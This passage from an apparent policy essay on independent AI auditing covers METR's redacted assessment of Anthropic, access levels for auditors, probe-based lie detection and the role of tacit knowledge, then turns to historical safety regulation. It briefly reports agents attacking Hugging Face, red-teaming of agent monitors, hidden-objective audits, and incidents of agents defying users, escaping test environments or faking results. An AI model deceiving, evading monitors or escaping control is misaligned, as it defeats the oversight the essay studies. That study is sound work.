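- Terms of engagement should be standard, so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor.
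- People who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, should have to wait first.
- Auditors should choose their own measures and be able to change the scope of an audit when problems emerge.
- Companies should be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

The Hugging Face investigation, with its seven agreed questions, would not have met the condition on scope. The talks Reuters described were an attempt to set terms separately for each company, which standard terms should prevent.

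METR's recent publications describe the terms it negotiated with Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the changes it prompted were minor. By November the terms were better on paper. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that information.

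Anthropic then made far heavier use of its right to redact. The October review relied only on a risk report, so it contained few secrets. For its November assessment, METR saw a great deal of internal data, so Anthropic had much more to remove. Deeper access won't necessarily inform the public better if the developer controls how much of the evidence is published.

### METR's November report and the parliamentary request

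The November assessment estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

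METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On METR's main measure, an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks, scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

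METR says at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it, which gives readers more reason to want to see it.

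An outside evaluator's verdict can substitute for secret evidence only when the evidence is clear, because experts may read ambiguous evidence differently and the verdict alone doesn't show whether they would. Cotra had made a similar argument in September. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught the models to pass them. Cotra therefore thought it premature to talk about "verifying" or "auditing" companies' safety claims, and argued that the field can't develop standards while it has to rely on opaque judgement.

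METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

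In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic allowed METR to publish this disagreement, but the redactions made it much harder for anyone else to check METR's conclusions.

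On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic to ask for METR's full, unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a reply that the committee has published, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the missing information was commercially very sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White also accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was continuing to assess.

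Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity might justify withholding material from publication, but not from a committee that could read it in private. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

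Anthropic's reason is better than ordinary commercial secrecy, because a company that thinks AI is advancing too fast shouldn't give its rivals a guide to advancing faster. But this is an argument against publication. A confidential copy would help other developers only if it leaked, and White's letter did not address the option of sharing one.

Other parts of the British state can see more. According to *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), an MP's written question and the government's answer of 3 December, AISI was still testing the most capable models before their release, although it had lost early access to some of them in September. But AISI has no more legal right to those models than Byrne's committee has to METR's evidence.

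### How much access an audit needs

If limited access were enough for a good audit, developers could more easily justify giving outsiders only that. An auditor with black-box access sees only a model's outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its weights and the internal activity that produces each output. Black-box access is much easier to give, and anyone can get it for a public model.

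A 2025 experiment suggests that auditors with only black-box access can miss a great deal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues asked teams of auditors to find a model's hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues recount that auditors with the model's weights and training data uncovered it, while the team that could only send the model requests did not. With so few teams, differences in skill might explain part of the result. The experiment also doesn't show how much the weights helped compared with the training data, which may have contained strong clues.

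Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the value of access more precisely. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do an auditor's job, and then varied three resources:

- access, meaning how much of the audited model's internal activity the probe could see;
- data, meaning how many queries to the model it could learn from;
- compute, meaning the size of the probe itself.

A neural network processes its input through a series of hidden layers before it gives an answer. At the lowest level of access, the probe had access only to the answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answer, then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. By testing many combinations of query count and access level, the researchers could find those that worked equally well. If many queries with little access worked as well as a few queries with full access,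 an auditor could substitute one for the other.

They did this for three audit tasks. In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. If *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for a person *x*, and *a* records which group the person belongs to, the gap is

Δ = | average of *f*(*x*) when *a* = 1 − average of *f*(*x*) when *a* = 0 |

The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. Greater access reduced the average error in the probe's estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and for reasonably large probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see enough outputs already has the information needed to estimate it.

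In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers some of the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers measured success by the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe had only the model's final yes-or-no predictions, the result was about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries or the probe's size. Including the score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first one another 0.05. More data helped only up to about 100 queries per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

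This task is most relevant to an outsider who doesn't trust the developer. An auditor who sees only outputs has to trust that they really came from the model. Faking a series of consistent internal states is much harder than swapping one answer for another.

The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In some conversations the model had instructions to deceive the user about whether a statement was true, and in others to answer truthfully. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. On the same measure, where 0.5 is guessing, the scores were:

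| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data did not quite make up for lacking access to a single hidden layer. Access to each further layer added 0.01 or less, so an auditor would gain little from seeing the rest of the model. Mistral's model was an exception because deeper layers kept helping and extra data could substitute for them.

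A developer could use these results to offer something between black-box access and handing over the weights, such as letting auditors see the last hidden layer through a secure interface. But the probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on, such as when a model denies knowing the answer to a question from someone with harmful intentions. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More access and more data sometimes lowered scores on these new lies, probably because the probe learned the peculiarities of the lies in its training set. An auditor looking for unfamiliar kinds of deception therefore can't rely on access alone.

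The study has other limits. The models in the fairness and manipulation tasks had only five inputs. The probes for lie detection had at most 30,000 parameters, so the finding that compute matters little does not apply to work on the scale of the Hugging Face investigation, which used $400,000 of AI. None of the tasks resembled METR's work at Anthropic, where much of the evidence came from interviews and company records, which an outsider can't replace with more queries to a model.

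Goyal and colleagues did not need a frontier developer's cooperation for any of this, because they used open-weight models and small models they trained themselves. Outsiders can evidently work out what access to ask for, even if they can't make a developer grant it.

### Legal access, audit levels and independent funding

Outsiders need a developer's permission because the law gives them no right of access, and building frontier models would not change that. Anthropic has no more right to inspect OpenAI's internal models than METR does. A safety-minded developer can give outsiders access to its own models, as Anthropic partly did, but it can't make a rival do the same.

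The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers the right to see the largest developers' records. This would avoid much of the conflict between Byrne and Anthropic, because a verifier could alert an official who has the power to act, without revealing the company's methods to rivals. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the public gets a summary or redacted report, and the company's board and, in some cases, regulators get the full version. A law could also abolish silent exit and let investigators of a serious incident choose their own questions. However, an American law would not necessarily help a British committee.

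Legal access would not settle how thorough an audit has to be. METR's name appears on both a short document review and an 11-week assessment inside a company, and the public could easily give them equal weight. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences clear. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes safety decisions.

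Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is level 2, which requires auditors to see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and take a broader view of its risks. The Frontier Risk Report and METR's November assessment both moved toward level 2. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even a legal right to see everything would not currently give auditors that much certainty. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, since a company can change its models within days of an audit.

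Evaluators can also depend on companies for money. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Its admission about the Frontier Risk Report concerned working relationships rather than payment. An evaluator with a large endowment would still have to worry about whether the company would grant it access again the next year. Evaluators therefore need a legal right of access as well as independent funding.

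Even an auditor with full legal access may go easy on a company that pays it and can replace it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation under government-approved standards. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers but leave the largest developers to hire them, so each verifier would still have a reason to please the developer that hired it. Congress could remove that reason by having the Commerce Department collect a fee from the developers and assign a verifier to each one.

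## Whether writing safety rules takes experience of training frontier models

A verifier with full legal access could still fail if nobody on its staff understood what the developer showed them. Some of what frontier developers know may be tacit knowledge, which people can't easily write down. Outsiders can't get this knowledge by reading more disclosures, so if good rules depend on it, the claim that only developers can set safety norms becomes much stronger.

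### Lasers and bombs

The idea that scientists rely on tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, as the sociologist Harry Collins acknowledges in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since most people can do it, few can say how, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions.

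Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found the same thing in physics laboratories. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser, and published papers about it. The following year Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked at one.

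He later gave an example in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* of what the papers left out. The laser had a large, heavy capacitor connected to its top electrode. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, making the lead too long for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

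MacKenzie and Spinardi's study of nuclear weapons, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), is closer to AI safety because it concerns a dangerous technology that governments want to control. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. With Stalin's full support, the Soviet team took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The team spent much of that time producing plutonium, but MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that it also had to recreate skills that no document could supply.

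American weapons designers said much the same about their own work. One had tried to write a classified textbook of bomb design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, others said that a new designer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful, and that the country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

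But he also warned readers to treat such testimony cautiously, because some of it came from people who opposed a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to present their judgment as irreplaceable. One source said of cruder bombs that "much of the physics of nuclear weapons is quite forgiving", and nearly all other countries' first tests seem to have worked. The importance of tacit knowledge is disputed in science generally, and Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) called it moot. Frontier developers have a similar interest in saying that nobody else can understand their work.

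### Why it might matter for AI

Anthropic made a version of the argument in 2023, when it wrote that science and engineering rarely advance quickly without close contact with the thing under study, and that there are too many possible AI systems and safety failures to explore through theory alone. It warned that people who try can easily focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Anthropic was defending its research, but a legislator could make the same mistakes.

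Experience training frontier models may help people write safety rules. People with this experience have seen models that looked incapable improve sharply after a better prompt, better tools or a little more training, so they are less likely to conclude from a low test score that a model lacks an ability. They know roughly which protections a company can run at scale, how much computing power these use and how often they block harmless requests. They may also be able to tell when a company is making an implausible claim that a safeguard is impossible or that a worrying result is a quirk of the test.

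Collins's study of physicists illustrates why access alone might not make up for lacking this experience. The laboratories he studied competed with each other, but almost none refused visitors. Some answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, and they still appeared open because visitors didn't know what else to ask. An evaluator with full access to a developer's offices could likewise hear only true answers and still miss the main problem.

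The same study also gives a good reason not to defer to whoever built the thing first. One version of the laser needed electrodes in a special curved shape. The laboratory that supplied the design passed on equations for the shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another cut the shapes roughly with templates and a file, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. The originators were skilled, but they didn't know which features of their design mattered. A regulator who wrote their specification into a rule would have required unnecessary precision.

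### Which parts of rule-making need it

Making a safety rule involves tasks that take different skills: choosing which harms to prevent, setting the threshold at which the rule applies, designing tests, judging the evidence and enforcing the rule.

Deciding which harms safety rules should cover takes very little knowledge of how to train a model. A biologist can judge better than a machine-learning engineer what help a would-be bioweapon maker lacks. California's legislators made a political judgment when they decided how many deaths or how much damage would count as a catastrophe.

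Thresholds are harder to write because someone has to specify which abilities would make a model dangerous and how those abilities would show up. Painter described this as part of the work of METR's policy team, so outsiders already do it. Training frontier models hasn't made it easy for developers. Anthropic had trained several before it wrote its first responsible scaling policy, but still found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected.

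Test designers mainly need practice in getting models to perform well, a skill that overlaps with training them but is distinct from it. Outsiders have been good enough at this to advise both governments and developers. In September 2024, METR suggested how the US AI Safety Institute could expand its draft guidance on capability elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. A year later, METR published a review of how OpenAI had tested its open-weight model, gpt-oss, for dangerous capabilities. METR had recommended changes to the experiments, and the review also covered what OpenAI did in response.

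Judging evidence probably depends most on experience. MacKenzie describes a comparable task at the Livermore weapons laboratory. Factories reported small nicks and scratches on bomb parts, and designers decided whether each defect mattered. In the late 1980s they handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system, and no manual could have listed every possible scratch. An evaluator who finds that a model deceived its user in a few test runs has a similar problem. The deception may be a harmless result of a badly worded task or an early sign of something serious, and someone who has watched many models go through training is more likely to have seen it before.

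Writing safety rules only partly requires experience of training frontier models. Any competent social scientist could have made METR's criticisms of Anthropic's internal survey. For harder cases, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This request for access leaves open who should do the analysis, but someone who had assembled training data would understand it better.

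Enforcement requires legal power and staff who can follow a technical argument. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Common Dreams reported two experts' view that no US government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Working with outside experts can give an agency the expertise it lacks, but METR has no similar way to gain the power to compel testimony.

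### How outsiders get the experience

Collins and Evans write in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that tacit knowledge "can be gained only through social interaction". An organisation can therefore acquire it by hiring people who have it or by working beside them, without training a frontier model itself.

Several of the best-known outside norm-setters did exactly this:

| Person | At developers | At outside bodies |
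|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI until 2021; board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation since September 2026 | Founded ARC in 2021; head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 |
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI | Led ARC Evals, which became METR in December 2023; METR's head of research from April 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | A research leader at AISI from 2024 |
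| Jasmine Wang | OpenAI intern in 2019; OpenAI again from 2025 to 2026 | Led a team at AISI in between |
| Mikita Balesni | OpenAI until 2026 | Founding member of Apollo Research in 2023 |

Government AI safety institutes and frontier developers draw on the same small group of researchers. In 2018, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei wrote a paper together at OpenAI about making AI safer by having systems debate each other. By 2024, Christiano was working for the US AI Safety Institute, Irving was at its British counterpart, and Amodei was running Anthropic.

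Experience also goes out of date. Christiano left OpenAI two years before GPT-4 came out, and models have changed a lot since. He still contributed much of the design of responsible scaling policies in 2023, which suggests that designing such a policy doesn't take very recent experience, though judging the evidence from a new training method might.

Short stays inside a company can keep that knowledge current. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities in the companies' defences. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have such access throughout development, because the faults behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before there was a final model to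 test.

Outsiders can also practise on open-weight models without a developer's permission. They can train these models further, look at their internal activity and learn how much a better set-up raises a model's score. AISI found that such models were only some months behind the frontier in cyber ability. But outsiders can't learn this way what goes wrong in the largest training runs, or how to contain a powerful agent, which even AISI got wrong in 2026.

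Many people at these organisations have never worked for a developer. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that it hired from top PhD programmes and gave permanent jobs to some of its contractors. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, was previously a grantmaker at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. That investigation influenced the industry more than almost any other outside work. But the investigators could ask OpenAI's researchers questions, and their technical point of contact was Tomek Korbak, who had previously worked at Anthropic.

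By early October 2026 OpenAI had fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied leaking to the press and wrote that colleagues were now afraid to work as they used to. They said that OpenAI had encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations, and that people who work on safety need that help because they see new risks first. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Whichever account is right, outsiders learn much of what they know about frontier models from conversations with people like Korbak. If employees become unsure which conversations could get them fired, outsiders will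 learn less, even if their formal access stays the same.

The careers in the table show that outside norm-setters benefit from having frontier developers to learn from, but not that someone who wants better norms has to start another developer. A defender of building frontier models can fairly reply that all this knowledge came from somebody who trained them. Without OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Barnes and Irving would have had to learn elsewhere. But neither company needed persuading to build frontier models, and both would have existed without Anthropic.

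### The price in independence

People who move between developers and evaluators keep their friends and sometimes their financial interests. In September 2026, critics began to examine METR's ties after Amodei named it as an example of an embedded evaluator and compared the arrangement to bank supervision.

In the fullest attack, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges answered no. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that the rules on accountants' independence would disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. METR also had only about 35 employees, and Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

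Gyges also objected to METR's finances. The free tokens METR accepts from AI companies are worth a lot of money, and it recently received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving. The main donors to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspected that the $10 million had always been meant for METR but admitted there was no proof.

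Two days later, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives also thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR.

METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended, and it has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. METR says its published policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. People in the industry said that AI safety research has always been a small field and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models.

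The timing of Christiano's appointment answers the suggestion that his board seat influenced the investigation, but it doesn't address concerns about METR's later work at OpenAI, which will continue while he is on the board. METR's shortage of staff is easier to fix, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million. Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's powers, though METR has never claimed to have them. The social ties are the hardest problem, partly because they are one of the ways METR learns what to look for.

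The comparison with accountants also assumes a large profession in which another firm can step in when one has a conflict of interest. Frontier AI is a small field, more like bomb design, where one interviewee estimated that the United States never had more than about eighty good designers. If the government barred everyone with friends at a developer, it would exclude many of the people best able to spot a misleading claim. Some of their replacements would come from contractors such as Booz Allen, which already tests AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI complained to Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model writes insecure code.

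A mixed team would reduce the problem. Former developers could explain what the evidence probably means, and people with no ties to the company could decide what to conclude and publish. This would also guard against the opposite failure, in which a regulator relies on a company's own staff to certify its products, as American aviation officials did with Boeing. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's risk reports in public, which suggests that its ties don't always stop it from speaking out.

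### Whether standards can rest on judgment

Cotra argues that standards can't rest on opaque judgment, so one remedy is to publish as much of the evidence as possible. This depends much less on who the evaluators' friends are. Readers would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could assess its judgment calls themselves and more easily spot evaluators who were incompetent or friendly to the companies. Cotra also expects outside scientists to want a different balance between safety and speed, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain far less than company employees from going faster.

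The studies of tacit knowledge suggest that publishing evidence will not be enough. Collins mentions an unusually thorough article on the TEA laser, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. When an American laboratory decided to follow it, the staff first telephoned its authors, and after the call they changed the electrode material. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had an appendix on its methods but left out the prompts and code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as Cotra can, which seems optimistic, because a reader hasn't spent six days at OpenAI learning how its agents ordinarily behave.

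However, Collins's physicists needed tacit knowledge to build the laser, but hardly any to see whether it worked. Safety standards are mostly about whether something works. If a developer says that its safeguards stop people from getting help with a weapon, testers can try to get past them. If they succeed, they have refuted the claim, however much unwritten skill either side used. In such cases Cotra is right that people can use published evidence for most of what they now leave to trusted judgment.

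Nobody can test this way whether a future model will escape human control, because a failed test would be the disaster itself. Nuclear weapons are again a parallel, since the United States no longer explodes its weapons to check them. Its weapons laboratories have supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, but the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that their senior managers say confidence in the stockpile ultimately rests on the judgment of weapons scientists. A government can evidently run a very demanding safety and reliability programme on judgment that outsiders can't inspect, so Cotra's claim is too strong as a general rule.

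But the weapons scientists had earned some of that trust, because for decades they had been able to check their predictions against real explosions. Designers would not use a new computer model until it reproduced the results of earlier tests, and even then they considered a prediction pretty good if the actual yield came within 25% of it. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting when AI systems will try to escape control, and years of training frontier models don't provide one. So opaque judgment is currently a poor basis for standards, whether it comes from METR or Anthropic. Experts could start building such a record by publishing their predictions before each new model is tested and deployed. They would have plenty of outcomes to compare those predictions with, since METR has already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, broke out of test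 environments or faked results.

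## Who set safety rules in other industries

Like AI developers today, the companies that made boilers, cars, medicines, chemicals and aircraft, or ran nuclear reactors, knew more than anyone else about a dangerous product. In some of these industries the producers wrote the safety rules, and in others people who had never made the product wrote them. All six industries have long accident records, which give at least a rough idea of how well the rules worked.

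| Industry | Who proposed the rules | Did they make the product? | How they got access | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | An insurer, then a committee of engineers | Mostly not | Boiler owners wanted insurance | US deaths fell from 259 in 1880 to 12 in 2001 |
| Cars | Volvo (the three-point belt); Ralph Nader, Congress and insurers (much of the rest) | Only Volvo | Published documents, the law, and buying cars | US deaths per mile fell by about three-quarters after 1966 |
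| Medicines | Government reviewers and Congress | No | Companies had to submit evidence before selling | The US largely escaped the thalidomide disaster |
| Chemicals | The manufacturers' trade association | Yes | Members reported on themselves | Members' pollution fell no faster than other companies'; they may have had fewer accidents |
| Nuclear power | An institute run by the operators | They ran the reactors | Every operator joined and accepted inspections | Emergency shutdowns became much rarer |
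| Aircraft | A regulator, which let Boeing staff do much of the checking | The regulator didn't, Boeing did | The law | A very good record until two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people |

### Steam boilers

According to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB), a boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days in the 1850s. Many people dismissed the explosions as acts of God. A group of businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, thought inspections could prevent them, and in 1866 they founded HSB to sell inspection and insurance together. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (c. 1916) traces this idea to an English company that had started selling both in 1859.

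HSB got access to boilers through their owners, who had to admit its inspectors if they wanted insurance. The manufacturers had no say. Fitch estimated that boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection. In 1915, inspectors found 178,992 defects, 22,077 of them dangerous. An insurer that examines thousands of boilers from many manufacturers can learn things that no single manufacturer knows. In 1888 HSB developed its own boiler standards, and a year later the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them under another name, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*.

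These standards were voluntary, and boilers kept exploding. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts then adopted a short set of boiler rules, and other states passed different ones. One campaigner for uniform laws recalled seeing a boiler with 22 official stamps on it.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911 to write a single boiler code. Brennan lists eight members: two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer, two professors and two other engineers. Producers therefore helped write the code but couldn't control it. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* recounts that some manufacturers opposed the code's limits on steam pressure, and that one accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. ASME finished the code in 1914 but had no power to enforce it. State inspectors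 had that power, and in 1919 they formed a national board to apply the code uniformly. ASME reports that 49 states and every Canadian province have now made parts of the code law.

Boiler explosions killed 259 people in 1880, according to HSB figures in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. In 2001, boilers and other pressure vessels killed 12 people, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Injuries Increased in 2001* (2002). The code can't explain the whole decline, because factories also switched from steam engines to electric motors. Safety can also improve before a law takes effect. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* found that steamboat boilers had become steadily safer from the beginning, though a federal law of 1852 also reduced explosions sharply at first. The paper suggests that the government may have done more good by researching boilers and publishing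 the results than by regulating them.

The insurers also couldn't help people who didn't want to be inspected. Fitch wrote that railway companies mostly left their locomotives uninsured, and that these had a very bad accident record. Explosions seemed to become less common only after a federal commission required its approval of how companies built and inspected the boilers. Legislators often resisted such rules. According to an old article in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes, they rejected inspection laws to spare the makers and buyers of portable boilers for farms and oil wells. Between 1886 and 1896, country districts had 1,985 reported explosions and towns had 157, although towns used much more steam power.

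### Cars

The three-point seat belt is probably the best example of a producer starting a safety norm. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed it with a single strap across the chest and lap, so the strongest parts of the body take the force of a crash. Volvo began fitting the belt in 1959 and let its competitors use the patent for free.

This is close to what Amodei means by a race to the top, but most of Volvo's rivals were slow to follow. The US government required belts in new cars from 1968, but only about one American in seven wore one in the early 1980s. Use rose sharply after states began to make it compulsory in 1984. Volvo proposed the norm and adopted it first, but governments did much to spread and enforce it.

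Ralph Nader, a lawyer who had never worked for a carmaker, influenced American car safety law. His 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* argued that carmakers knew how to build safer cars and chose not to. He relied heavily on court cases, patents and the industry's own technical papers. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. That September, Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for all new cars.

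Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. The rate had been falling for decades before the 1966 law, and better roads, better emergency care and campaigns against drunk driving contributed too. Still, Nader and Congress forced carmakers to stop treating safety as optional.

Insurers put pressure on carmakers by funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which buys cars from ordinary dealers and crash-tests them. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), insurers were well placed to do this because a few large companies can organise and pay for safety research much more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers who each benefit a little from it.

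In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier, at 40 miles an hour. Only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars performed acceptably, though all 11 were legal to sell. Manufacturers then strengthened their designs. Volvo's car was one of the three, which suggests its culture of safety had lasted. But the institute needed neither Volvo's help nor anyone's permission to test the other ten.

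### Medicines

In September 1960, the American company Merrell asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. Under the law at the time, Merrell could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

Each time Merrell submitted its thalidomide application, Kelsey objected that the evidence of safety was incomplete. In early 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in long-term users of the drug. She asked Merrell to show, among other things, that it was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors and contacted the FDA about 50 times. That November, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had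 only 17 known cases, which occurred partly because Merrell had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors as a supposed trial.

Kelsey was a doctor and pharmacologist who had never developed a drug for a company. As a student, she had helped the FDA work out which ingredient in a liquid medicine had poisoned over 100 people. She had also studied how rabbit embryos process quinine, so she knew that a drug could affect a fetus differently from its mother. Her experience testing for harm was more useful to her than experience making drugs would have been.

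The news of thalidomide also revived a drug bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had been struggling to pass. The 1962 law ended automatic approval. Companies now had to show through controlled studies that a drug worked, and the FDA had to approve it before they could sell it. Companies still ran and paid for most of the trials, but an outside agency made the decision. Critics have long argued that the law delays useful drugs, and that the public notices patients harmed by a bad drug more than those who die waiting for a good one. This is a serious objection to the FDA's caution, but it doesn't show that drug companies would decide better.

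### Chemicals and nuclear power

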